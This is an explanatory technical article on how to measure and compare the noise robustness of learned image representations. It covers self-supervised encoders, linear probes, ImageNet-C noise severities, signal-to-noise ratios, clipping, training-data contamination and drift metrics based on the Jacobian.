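# Noise robustness of learned representations: measuring it, comparing methods by ratios, and testing for shortcuts

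## What it means for a representation to be robust to noise

The noise robustness of a learned representation is the degree to which a trained model's output withstands random changes in its input. The model is an encoder, which is a function (usually a neural network) that maps an input such as a photograph or a sound recording to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is the input's representation. Other programs, such as a classifier or a depth estimator, work from the vector alone, so any damage noise does to it affects them all. Researchers measure noise robustness to choose an encoder for imperfect data and to test theories about which training methods discard irrelevant detail.

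### From a photograph to a vector

A colour photograph of a dog on a lawn, 224 pixels high and 224 wide, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. An encoder f reduces this input x to a representation f(x) of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, none of which has a label such as "dog" or "grass".

To find out what the vector contains, researchers fit a linear probe. They freeze the encoder's parameters, run many labelled photographs through it, and train a linear classifier (or a linear regression) on the resulting vectors. For two classes, dog and cat, the probe computes a weighted sum w·f(x) + b and returns "dog" when the sum is positive. The probe is deliberately simple, so that it succeeds only if the encoder has already arranged the classes so that a flat boundary can separate them. In *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution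 Shifts and Corruptions?*, Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear probe to each of six encoders using clean labelled photographs, then tested it on corrupted ones.

All six encoders were trained with self-supervision, which uses no labels, so the network is never told that a photograph shows a dog. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) say that the designer instead specifies what is uninformative. For example, a dog is still a dog in a tighter crop or a paler print. Copies altered in these ways are called views, and two families of methods use them differently.

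Joint-embedding methods compare representations. The training program makes two views of the dog photograph, encodes both, and adjusts the encoder to bring the two vectors together. Van Assel and colleagues analyse a version that minimises the average of ‖f(τ₁(x)) − f(τ₂(x))‖², where τ₁ and τ₂ are random alterations. On its own, this loss can be minimised by giving every photograph the same vector, a failure known as collapse. They prevent it by requiring the matrix f(τ(x))f(τ(x))ᵀ, averaged over the data, to equal the identity. A constant vector c gives ccᵀ, which has rank at most one and so cannot equal the identity when the representation has more than one coordinate. BYOL (2020) and DINO (2021) avoid collapse through the design of the network. Both train a "student" encoder to match a "teacher" whose parameters are a slow running average of the student's. A joint-embedding predictive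 architecture (JEPA), proposed by Yann LeCun in 2022, predicts the representation of a hidden part of the image from the visible part. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) lists its components as a context encoder for the visible part, a target encoder for the hidden part, and a predictor that links them. *Social-JEPA* (2026) writes the loss as ‖p(z_c) − sg(z_t)‖², where z_c and z_t are the context and target representations, p is the predictor, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that the update treats the target as fixed. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, counts JEPAs as a third family beside generative and contrastive training, but their loss, like those of BYOL and DINO, contains no pixels, which is the property that matters for noise.

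Reconstruction methods pair the encoder with a decoder, which maps the representation back to pixels, and train this autoencoder to reduce the difference between the original photograph and the rebuilt one. If the representation is large enough, the pair can learn to copy the input, so most versions first corrupt or remove part of it. They minimise the average of ‖x − D(E(τ(x)))‖², where x is the original photograph, E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and τ is the corruption. The masked autoencoder (MAE), which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021, hides patches of the photograph for the decoder to fill in. An error in a pixel of the lawn adds as much to the loss as an equal error in a pixel of the dog. Collapse, where the encoder maps every photograph to the same vector, is a poor solution here because no decoder can rebuild different photographs from that vector.

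### Two meanings of robustness

Adding input noise to the dog photograph gives x + ε, where each of the 150,528 values receives an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, the noise level. "The representation is robust" can mean that the vector moves little, so that ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖ is small compared with the distances between different photographs. It can also mean that the vector keeps the information the task needs, so that the probe still returns "dog". Authors easily conflate the two. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) compares two classifiers under distortions stronger than those in training, and concludes from their accuracy that one has representations "more stable and informative" than the other. Accuracy is evidence of how informative the representations are, but it does not show how far the vectors moved.

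A constant encoder, with f(x) = c for every x, shows that a representation can be unmoved by noise and still carry no information about its input. Noise never changes its vector, so by the standard of movement it is the most robust encoder possible, yet it cannot tell the dog from a cat or a blank page. On a test set with equal numbers of dogs and cats, its probe gets 50 per cent right with or without noise, and so keeps 100 per cent of its clean score. Joint-embedding training can collapse to this same encoder. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026), which applies a JEPA to problems in physics, notes that without further regularisation both of its encoders can become constant and satisfy the training objective trivially.

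Partial versions of this failure are harder to spot. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines a pair of inputs whose true classes differ although the classifier's internal output is identical. For example, a picture of a dog might be changed into a picture of a wolf without changing its vector. The encoder is very stable across this change, but its output can't be used to tell the two pictures apart. Even when an encoder does separate the classes, a small movement of the vector can change the probe's answer if the picture lies close to the probe's boundary.

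Noise can also move a representation a long way without changing a probe's answer. Suppose the first of two coordinates records evidence for dog over cat, and the second records graininess. The clean dog is at (2, 0) and a clean cat is at (−2, 0). Noise moves the dog to (1.9, 40), a shift about ten times the distance between the clean dog and cat, but a probe that reads only the first coordinate still returns "dog". In general, if noise shifts the representation by δ, the probe's sum changes by w·δ, which is zero whenever δ is perpendicular to w, however long δ is.

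Nothing in JEPA training rules this out. *Social-JEPA* points out that if the prediction error is zero, it stays zero when one multiplies all representations by any invertible matrix A and adjusts the predictor to match. If A stretches the graininess coordinate a hundredfold, the noisy dog lies 4,000 units from the clean one, but a linear probe with rescaled weights gives the same answers as before. Two encoders can therefore have the same training loss and the same accuracy under noise while their raw movement differs by any factor.

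Among encoders in practical use, the two properties tend to go together. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested encoders from OpenAI's CLIP family, which learn from pairs of images and text, and Meta's DINO v2 family. For each photograph they measured the radius of the smallest ball that encloses the representations of all its perturbed versions. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, but with exceptions. Although CLIP's representations spread most under defocus blur, its ImageNet classifier lost more accuracy under glass blur (9.4 percentage points, against 8.3 under defocus blur).

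Their attempt to improve CLIP is better evidence that a representation can become more stable but less useful. They fine-tuned it with one loss term that rewards stability and another, with weight λ, that keeps the representations of clean images close to their original positions. With λ = 1, the representations became more stable under JPEG compression and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. With λ = 0, which leaves only the stability term, the representations still became more stable, but the encoder lost some of its usefulness, a step towards the constant encoder.

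### Random noise, adversarial perturbation and wrong labels

Random noise does not depend on the encoder, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to cause an error. Resistance to one is only weak evidence of resistance to the other. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describes the usual kind of adversarial perturbation as a change that alters the model's prediction but not the input's true label.

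A linear score shows how much the choice between random and adversarial noise matters. Let the score be v·x, where x has d input values. Gaussian noise at level σ has a length of about σ√d, but it spreads over all d directions, so it changes the score by only about σ‖v‖. An adversarial change of the same length, directed entirely along v, changes the score by σ√d‖v‖, which is √d times as much. For the dog photograph, √d is about 388. Real encoders are not linear, but over small changes they are close enough to linear for the comparison to be a fair guide. An encoder can therefore tolerate visible grain in a photograph and still fail under a change too faint to see.

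Defending a classifier against adversaries can also make it lose information. Jacobsen reports that classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to the reverse attack, in which the true class changes but the prediction stays the same.

Label noise leaves the input unchanged but gives it the wrong label, as when the dog photograph is labeled "cat". A self-supervised encoder never uses the labels, so these errors cannot affect it. They can shift the decision boundary of the linear probe, though, and a badly fitted probe may make a good representation look poor.

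### From denoising autoencoders to corruption benchmarks

Early work treated robustness more as a way to learn better features than as a property to report. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) proposed that "partially destroyed inputs should yield almost the same representation". They reasoned that the stable structure of an image depends on many pixels at once, so part of the image should suffice to recover it. During training only, they set a random fraction of the input values to zero and had an autoencoder rebuild the original. They then used the trained autoencoder to initialize a classifier.

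Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, measured the property directly in single units of a network. They set each unit's threshold so that it fired on about one per cent of random inputs. Then they took an input that excited the unit strongly, shifted or rotated it slightly, and counted how often the unit still fired. The invariance score is S = L/G, where L is the firing rate on these altered inputs and G is the rate on random ones. Dividing by G prevents a constant encoder from scoring well. A unit that is always on has L = 1 and G = 1 and scores 1, whereas a unit that fires on 30 per cent of altered inputs and one per cent of random ones scores 30. In their test on natural video, single-layer autoencoders scored 25.88 without regularisation and 32.41 at best. Networks whose units had all learned nearly the same function tended to score very low.

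In *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) added a penalty to the reconstruction error to make the representation stable. The penalty, λ‖J_f(x)‖², is the sum of the squared derivatives of every representation coordinate with respect to every input value, weighted by λ. They observed that the penalty alone would lead to a "useless constant representation", and that the need to reconstruct the input prevents this. They also noted that a denoising autoencoder trains the encoder and decoder together to give a steady reconstruction, so the decoder may provide some of that stability and the representation itself need not be steady.

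Rifai and colleagues reported a strong correlation between small derivatives and low classification error. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their method had both the smallest derivatives and the lowest error, 1.14 per cent against 1.78 for a plain autoencoder. But a denoising autoencoder trained with masking had larger derivatives than an autoencoder regularised by weight decay (7.87 against 5.00, in units of 10⁻⁴) and a lower error (1.57 per cent against 1.68). The errors were also measured on ordinary test images after further supervised training, so they show that stability helped learning but not how the features behave under noise.

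Benchmarks of corrupted images, above all ImageNet-C, made accuracy under corruption the result to report and gave researchers a shared set of corrupted photographs to measure it on. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019.

### What "A is twice as robust as B" leaves unsaid

An accuracy of 60 per cent under noise is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on the number of classes, the photographs and the strength of the noise. Testing two encoders on the same noisy photographs holds these fixed, which is the main reason for comparing methods. Clean accuracy can't replace this test, because the encoder that does better on clean images can do worse on corrupted ones. In tests by Chhipa and colleagues, DINO had the lowest error on clean images, 24.7 per cent against 29.5 for SwAV, a joint-embedding method based on clustering. Averaged over corruptions, SwAV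 had a slightly lower error than DINO, 70.5 per cent against 71.5.

A claim that encoder A is twice as robust as encoder B on photographs like the one of the dog needs to specify the kind of noise, because a different kind can reverse the order. Liu and colleagues compared a DINO v2 encoder with a CLIP encoder of the same architecture and size. Under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for DINO v2 and 0.084 for CLIP, so one could call DINO v2 more than twice as robust. Under defocus blur, the order reversed, with 0.146 for DINO v2 and 0.108 for CLIP. The radius measures how far the representation moves, so checking whether the probe still returns "dog" requires a different measurement.

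Whether one representation counts as twice as robust to noise as another can depend on the score. Van Assel and colleagues report linear-probe accuracy under Gaussian noise at several levels of severity. From the mildest level to the harshest, DINO fell from 67.6 to 59.0 per cent and MAE from 61.6 to 44.8. MAE lost 27.3 per cent of its starting accuracy and DINO lost 12.7 per cent, so MAE's relative loss was more than twice DINO's. At the harshest level, DINO's accuracy was 1.3 times MAE's.

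How the encoders were built and trained also affects what their scores mean. Van Assel and colleagues trained theirs on corrupted images, so the scores show how well each method learns from corrupted data, not how well an encoder trained on clean photographs handles a noisy one. Their BYOL encoder also had a different architecture from the other two. Chhipa and colleagues used one architecture throughout, but their DINO encoder had trained for 800 passes over the data and their SimSiam encoder, another joint-embedding method, for 100. A gap between two such encoders may come as much from the length of training as from the method. Encoder A may also be steady because it detects the green of the lawn, which survives heavy noise but predicts "dog" only if the dogs in the test set are standing on grass.

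## Choosing the noise and its strength

Comparing encoders A and B on noisy photographs requires deciding where to add the noise, what kind to add and how much. Each decision can change which encoder performs better.

### Where the noise enters

The simplest experiment adds noise only to the test photographs, as Chhipa and colleagues did with their six encoders. It measures how a trained encoder performs on input unlike its training data, such as an occasional grainy picture sent to a phone app.

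Some instruments never produce a clean image. *Ditch the Denoiser* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellite, which contain a grainy interference called speckle. An encoder for such data has to be trained on noisy images as well as applied to them, so the experiment also tests the training method. In a small demonstration, Lu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits, using a joint-embedding loss. A linear probe reached 91.2 per cent with clean images throughout and 64.6 per cent with Gaussian noise throughout (σ = 0.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1). With a network trained on clean images for 30 passes and on noisy ones for 20, the probe reached 83.1 per cent on the noisy test. The last two probes were both trained on noisy images, so the 18.5-point difference came from the images used to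 train the networks.

The effect of noise in the training data also depends on whether it is fixed or fresh. Van Assel and colleagues gave each training photograph one corruption and kept it throughout training. Two crops of such a photograph have the same noise wherever they overlap, so a joint-embedding encoder can use the noise to match them. If each crop gets new noise, the noise no longer helps. For a photograph x and crops τ₁ and τ₂, the encoder compares τ₁(x + γ) with τ₂(x + γ) when the noise γ is fixed, and τ₁(x) + γ₁ with τ₂(x) + γ₂ when it is fresh. Fixed noise imitates a damaged archive. Fresh noise is part of the training method, because it trains the encoder to ignore noise.

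Researchers can also add noise to the representation, which gives f(x) + η instead of f(x + ε). This noise bypasses the encoder, so the test measures how much noise the vector can tolerate before a probe or decoder fails. That matters if a system stores its vectors at low precision or sends them over a poor radio link. The size of η has to be proportional to the spread of each encoder's vectors. If B's vectors are ten times as long as A's, the same η is a tenth as strong for B.

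Noise can arise inside a representation even if nobody adds any. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) describes an autoencoder whose representation is the sum of m pairs of vectors, each linking a symbol (such as a chair's pose) to its value. Retrieving one value brings in interference from the other pairs. The derived signal-to-noise ratio is 1/m for each coordinate, so with eight pairs the interference has eight times the variance of the signal, even for a clean photograph.

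An encoder that works well on grainy test photographs may still learn badly from grainy training photographs, and doing either well does not guarantee that its vectors will remain usable after transmission over a poor radio link. Anyone claiming robustness therefore has to specify whether the noise was in the test inputs, the training data or the transmitted vectors.

### What kind of noise

Most studies start with independent Gaussian noise. Uniform noise between −a and a is also common. Its standard deviation σ is a/√3, so "noise of 0.26" can mean σ = 0.26 or, if 0.26 is the limit of a uniform range, σ = 0.15.

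An encoder can reduce the effect of independent noise by averaging over pixels. If it averages one colour over a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, noise with σ = 0.26 changes that average by only about 0.26/√256 = 0.016. Averaging helps much less when the noise is spatially correlated, so that neighbouring pixels brighten or darken together. In the extreme case, every pixel in the patch changes by the same amount, and the average changes by the full 0.26. Fog and uneven shadow are close to this case, so an encoder that blurs its input may be much less robust to fog than to grain at the same σ.

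A structured distractor, such as a television playing behind a robot arm, has its own patterns from one frame to the next. An encoder that learns by predicting later frames can lower its loss by tracking the television, but not by tracking independent noise, which can't be predicted from earlier frames.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) note that speech researchers concentrate on everyday interference such as street noise, background chatter and wind. Chatter occupies the same frequencies as the speaker's voice, while a steady hiss spreads its energy more widely, so the two can pose quite different problems even at equal energy.

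Typing errors have no σ, so their strength is usually measured as the share of characters that change. If 2 per cent of characters are wrong, a five-letter word has roughly a 10 per cent chance of containing an error. The effect depends on which word is misspelt, since an error in "dog" does more damage to the meaning of a sentence about a dog than an error in "the".

Results for one kind of noise cannot be assumed to hold for others, even similar ones. In tests by Chhipa and colleagues, SwAV had the lowest average error under Gaussian noise, at 71 per cent, against 73 for BYOL and 74 for SimSiam. Under impulse noise, which turns scattered values fully dark or fully bright, BYOL and SimSiam both had 81 per cent and SwAV had 82. The gaps are small and each method had only one trained encoder, so these results show that the order is unstable but do not prove that BYOL handles impulse noise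 better. The changes can be large between less similar corruptions, such as JPEG compression and defocus blur in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

### ImageNet-C and its severities

Many image studies use ImageNet-C instead of designing their own noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The noise group contains Gaussian noise, impulse noise and shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor. The summary score, called the mean corruption error, compares a classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network.

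They varied each corruption from image to image where they could, so no two photographs have the same fog. They also saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the noise, so the noise in each file differs slightly from the noise the program added.

The code gives the exact strengths. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, contains an adapted copy that uses σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for Gaussian noise on ordinary-sized photographs. For images 32 pixels wide or smaller, σ ranges only from 0.04 to 0.10 across the same five severities.

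| Severity | σ, 0–1 scale | σ, 0–255 scale | Signal-to-noise ratio if pixel standard deviation is 0.25 | σ for images up to 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 9.9 dB | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 30.6 | 6.4 dB | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 45.9 | 2.9 dB | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66.3 | −0.3 dB | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 96.9 | −3.6 dB | 0.10 |

Severity 5 on a small image is therefore weaker than severity 2 on a large one. For some corruptions, a higher severity is not always harder. Chhipa and colleagues found that their encoders did worse at severity 2 than at severity 3 for snow, elastic distortion and saturation. The settings in YAMLE's copy may explain the saturation result. Severities 1 and 2 multiply the colour saturation by 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves the picture almost grey, while severity 3 doubles the saturation. So a curve of accuracy against severity is hard to interpret unless the physical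 settings appear beside it.

### Units and decibels

The same noise can appear in papers as σ = 0.1, σ = 25.5 or σ = 0.44. The first two differ only in whether pixel values run to 1 or to 255. The third is the value after input normalisation, which subtracts an average from every colour value and divides by a standard deviation. For ImageNet photographs this standard deviation is usually about 0.225, and 0.1/0.225 ≈ 0.44.

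Adding noise with σ = 0.1 after this step instead of before it makes the noise less than a quarter as strong relative to the picture. It can also make a comparison unfair. If A's program divides by 0.225 and B's divides by 0.5, σ = 0.1 after normalisation corresponds to 0.0225 on A's original photographs and 0.05 on B's. Adding the noise before either program processes the picture avoids this.

Resizing also changes the noise. Lu and colleagues added noise to the original photographs before resizing them, as happens with a real camera, and note that the actual noise level then varies between images. Halving a photograph's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels halves the σ of noise that is independent between pixels. A large photograph therefore reaches the encoder with less noise than a small one.

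The signal-to-noise ratio removes the dependence on scale. It is s²/σ², where s is the standard deviation of the clean image's pixel values, and in decibels it is

10 log₁₀(s²/σ²) = 20 log₁₀(s/σ).

For s = 0.25 and ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise, the ratio is 0.0625/0.0064 = 9.77, or 9.9 dB. For the strongest noise, the ratio is 0.0625/0.1444 = 0.43, or −3.6 dB. At 0 dB the noise has the same variance as the picture, and each doubling of σ subtracts about 6 dB.

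At a fixed σ, pictures with lower contrast have a lower signal-to-noise ratio. A picture of a dog in mist might have a contrast of s = 0.1, so at σ = 0.08 its ratio is 1.9 dB instead of 9.9 dB. Fixing σ suits researchers who want to imitate a particular camera. Keeping the noise equal relative to each picture's contrast requires fixing the decibels and setting σ = s × 10^(−dB/20) separately for each image.

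### What clipping does

Pixel values must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so after adding the noise, the ImageNet-C program clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. At severity 1, clipping hardly affects a mid-grey pixel. At severity 5, about 19 per cent of noisy values at mid-grey fall outside the range, and clipping reduces the noise's standard deviation there from 0.38 to about 0.32.

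Noise affects dark and bright pixels more than mid-gray ones. It can only brighten a black pixel, so at severity 5 it raises the pixel's average from 0 to about 0.15, and it lowers a white pixel's average from 1 to about 0.85. The noise is no longer Gaussian or zero-mean, and its strength depends on the picture. It also removes nearly a third of the contrast between black and white, which may explain part of an encoder's loss of accuracy at this level.

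Clipping also makes published decibel values harder to compare. For Gaussian noise with σ = 255 on the 0–255 scale, Lu and colleagues list a ratio of 0.72 dB on ImageNet. The formula above gives −12 dB for an image with s = 0.25. Most of the difference probably comes from measuring the noise after clipping and counting the image's average brightness as signal. Clipping reduces the standard deviation of the change at a mid-grey pixel from 1 to 0.43. If we take 0.45 as a typical average brightness, the ratio becomes (0.45² + 0.25²)/0.43² = 1.43, or about 1.6 dB. A reader comparing only the decibels would think this noise slightly milder than ImageNet-C's severity 4, although its σ is almost four times as large.

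Leaving the values unclipped preserves the Gaussian noise but gives the encoder pixel values that no image file contains. Reducing the photograph's contrast first leaves room for the noise within the valid pixel range, but the clean comparison must then use the low-contrast version. For most purposes, it is enough to clip the values and report the remaining noise as the root mean square difference between the noisy and clean pixels.

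### Noise the encoder has already seen

Training on noise can raise a robustness score substantially without changing the network's design. In 2020 results from the code repository *game of noise*, an ordinary ImageNet classifier classified 39.2 per cent of ImageNet-C images correctly. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 during training raised this to 49.4 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1 to 75.9 per cent. If encoder A had this training and encoder B did not, a reader unaware of this could attribute a ten-point advantage to A's design.

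Such gains extend to some kinds of noise that were absent from training. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) reports that its method, which trains classifiers with Gaussian noise, outperformed other training methods by 4.2 to 18.4 per cent on unforeseen kinds of noise. But Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. If an encoder was trained on Gaussian noise, a test with shot noise is therefore not wholly independent of its training, and good results on both kinds of noise do not establish resistance to blur.

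The random alterations in self-supervised training matter for the same reason. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then tried adding more of the same corruption to each view, the altered copy of an image used in training. With the heaviest fog, this raised the accuracy of VICReg, a joint-embedding method, from 43.5 to 70.9 per cent. The added corruption helped VICReg in 85 per cent of the combinations they tested and BYOL in 60 per cent, so it could change which method scored higher. Even standard recipes can include a corruption that later appears in the test. The default alterations for both methods blur some of the training images, although Van Assel and colleagues removed the blur for CIFAR-10.

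Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers to disclose it if they do. They also provide four extra corruptions, including speckle noise, for tuning a method while keeping the test corruptions unseen. This protocol assumes that researchers know what their training images contain, but they no longer do when an encoder is trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web.

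Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that large web collections already include most of ImageNet-C's corruptions. They searched one, LAION-400M, for terms related to the corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They then measured the distance between sets of images by comparing the averages and spreads of their CLIP representations. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their own benchmark, LAION-C, was about 70 away. LAION-C uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Accuracy results also support their argument, because on 16-class versions of the benchmarks, the scores of recent models level off on ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C.

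The search is good evidence that noisy and blurred pictures are in the training data, but it does not show how much they improve the scores. The accuracy results are weaker evidence that the LAION-C distortions are unfamiliar to the models, because Li and colleagues adjusted the strongest ones until either people or a current model could only guess. Low scores may therefore mean that the pictures no longer contain enough information. A direct test would be to train the same encoder twice, with and without the corrupted pictures. Until someone does this at web scale, a high ImageNet-C score for a web-trained encoder shows that it handles these corruptions, but not that it would handle new ones.

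### Drawing the samples

A good set of noise levels starts with no noise and ends where the best encoder's accuracy is close to chance, which is 6.25 per cent for 16 equally common classes. The levels between should form a logarithmic grid, with each σ a fixed multiple of the one before. Equal steps would put most of the measurements at the noisy end, where a step from 0.62 to 0.64 changes almost nothing, although the same step from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles the noise. One suitable grid on the 0–1 scale is 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64. For an image with s = 0.25, the nonzero levels run from 21.9 to −8.2 dB before clipping. ImageNet-C's Gaussian severities are also nearly logarithmic, with each σ about one and a half times the last, but they cover only 9.9 to −3.6 dB. A first run with few photographs shows where accuracy falls fastest, and extra levels should be added there.

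Every encoder should receive the same noise. The program draws a random pattern z for each photograph x, saves the pattern or its seed, and gives both encoders x + σz. Each encoder then applies its own resizing and normalisation. Sharing the noise makes the comparison more precise because an unlucky pattern tends to hurt both encoders. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.41 points when their errors are independent and 0.63 points when their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Reusing z at every σ also keeps chance differences between patterns from making the curves jagged.

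Testing models on ready-made files gives them all the same noise. TensorFlow's edition of ImageNet-C, for example, has a separate set of 224 × 224 images for each corruption and severity. But a saved file contains only one draw of the noise, so when a model fails on a photograph, we can't tell whether it always would or only does under an unlucky pattern. Testing each photograph with several draws, perhaps five, distinguishes the two cases.

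More noise draws per photograph reduce only part of the variance of the average score, so they cannot replace more photographs. With N photographs and K draws of each, the variance is V₁/N + V₂/(NK), where V₁ is the variance between photographs and V₂ is the variance between draws of the same photograph. Suppose accuracy is near 50 per cent, V₁ is 0.15 and V₂ is 0.10. With 5,000 photographs, the standard error is 0.71 percentage points with one draw each, 0.58 with five, and 0.55 with unlimited draws. Li and colleagues used 4,368 photographs at every level of every distortion, chosen so that a difference of 3 per cent between models would be statistically significant.

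## Measuring how far the representation moves

The easiest measurements of robustness need no labels. A researcher encodes each clean photograph and its noisy copies, then measures how far each copy's vector is from the clean photograph's. This distance is hard to interpret on its own, and what it is compared with can determine which encoder looks more robust.

### What to divide the distance by

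Euclidean drift is the distance between the clean and noisy vectors,

‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖,

averaged over photographs and draws of noise. Its units are arbitrary, because rescaling the vectors changes the distance but not what a linear probe can read. Euclidean drift can show how one encoder responds as noise increases, but it can't rank two encoders.

Dividing by the length of the clean vector removes the units. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, do this for CLIP's image encoder with

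τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where n is uniform random noise. The weakness of τ is that a vector's length is its distance from the origin, and the origin has no special meaning in most representations. Suppose one coordinate equals 100 for every photograph and the others together have a length of about 1. Noise that replaces the informative part with that of an unrelated photograph moves the vector by about 1.4, so τ is only 0.014.

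Low drift can also accompany a wrong answer. Xing and colleagues altered images adversarially to make CLIP misclassify them, then added random noise. When the noise was weak, limited to 1/255 or 4/255, the representations of the altered images drifted less than those of clean images. Their drift rose disproportionately only under stronger noise.

Normalised drift uses the spread of the clean representations as its yardstick:

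average ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖ / average ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖,

where x and x′ are different clean photographs. Suppose noise moves A's vectors by 2.0 on average and B's by 0.5, so that B looks four times as steady. If clean photographs are typically 10 apart for A and 1 apart for B, the normalised drifts are 0.2 and 0.5, and A is the steadier encoder. A coordinate that is always 100 cancels out of both distances. The constant encoder gives 0/0, so it gets no score instead of a perfect one.

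A representation can lose all information about the photograph at a normalised drift below 1. When the drift and the distance used to normalise it are both root-mean-square distances, noise that turns each vector into that of a random other photograph gives a normalised drift of 1. Noise that sends every photograph to the average vector also removes all information about the photograph, but the normalised drift is only 1/√2, or about 0.71, because the mean squared distance between two independent photographs is twice that between a photograph and the average. Noise can also push vectors into a region where no clean photograph lies, and the normalised drift can then exceed 1 although the photographs remain distinguishable.

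Stretching one coordinate still changes the score, as when a hundredfold stretch made the graininess coordinate dominant. Whitening removes this dependence by rescaling the representation so that clean photographs vary equally in every direction. But it also magnifies directions in which clean photographs hardly differ, and noise may account for most of the movement in those directions.

The typical distance may also be the wrong scale for a fine-grained task. Two dogs of the same breed might be 1 apart when the average distance is 10. A drift of 2.0 is then small for telling dogs from cats, but it is twice the distance between the two dogs. Dividing the drift by the distance to the nearest other clean photograph gives a stricter figure.

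### Weak noise and the Jacobian

When noise is weak, the encoder's derivatives determine the drift. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every representation coordinate with respect to every input value, taken at the clean photograph x. For a small ε,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Jε,

so the squared drift is approximately ‖Jε‖² = εᵀJᵀJε. Independent noise with standard deviation σ has an average εεᵀ of σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. Therefore

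E‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² tr(JᵀJ) = σ²‖J‖²_F.

Here E is the average over noise draws, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖J‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries of J. Doubling σ doubles the root-mean-square drift. If the noise is correlated between pixels, with covariance matrix C, the expected squared drift becomes tr(JCJᵀ). So under correlated noise such as fog, an encoder with a smaller Frobenius norm can have a larger drift.

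The Frobenius norm combines all directions into one number. An encoder that stretches one input direction by 10 and flattens the rest has ‖J‖²_F = 100, and so does one that stretches 100 directions by 1. Random noise gives both the same expected squared drift, but a change of the same length in each encoder's worst direction moves the first encoder's vector ten times as far as the second's.

For the dog photograph and a representation with 1,000 coordinates, J has about 150 million entries. One can find the norm without computing them by adding weak noise, averaging the squared drift and dividing by σ². Repeating this at several noise levels also tests the approximation, because the quotient stays constant as long as the approximation holds.

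The approximation fails at large σ because J describes the encoder only at x. Consider a single unit with output tanh(10x), an S-shaped curve. At x = 0 its slope is 10. With σ = 1, the approximation predicts a squared drift of 100, but the true average is about 0.92 because the output stays between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0018. With the same σ, the approximation predicts 0.000003, but the true average is about 1.2 because the noise often carries the input across to the other end of the curve. Since the approximation can overestimate or underestimate the drift, which of two encoders drifts more can change as noise grows.

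Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) explains that such a network behaves linearly as long as the noise leaves the same units active. Stronger noise switches more units on or off, so J at the clean photograph no longer describes the result.

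Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, measured what happens further from the data. They took a point x₀ from the validation set, drew a random point x₁ at distance r from it, and computed a contraction ratio, which compares the distance after encoding with the distance before:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₀‖.

A contraction curve plots the average ratio against r. For very small r, the root-mean-square ratio is ‖J‖_F/√d, where d is the number of input values. Gaussian noise at level σ corresponds to r ≈ σ√d, so for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, σ = 0.1 gives r ≈ 2.8.

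For most of the encoders tested, the ratio fell with distance as units reached the flat ends of their activation curves. For the contractive autoencoder, which penalises ‖J‖²_F, the ratio instead rose at first, peaking at about the largest distance between two training examples. Its derivatives at the data therefore made it look steadier than it was at moderate distances. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) argues that sparsity, weight decay and denoising also push autoencoders towards contraction around their training points.

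The height of a contraction curve, like Euclidean drift, depends on the scale of the representation, since halving every representation halves the ratio at every distance. Encoders can still be compared by the curve's shape, which rescaling doesn't change. Rifai and colleagues note that equal contraction at all distances would only be a global change of scale.

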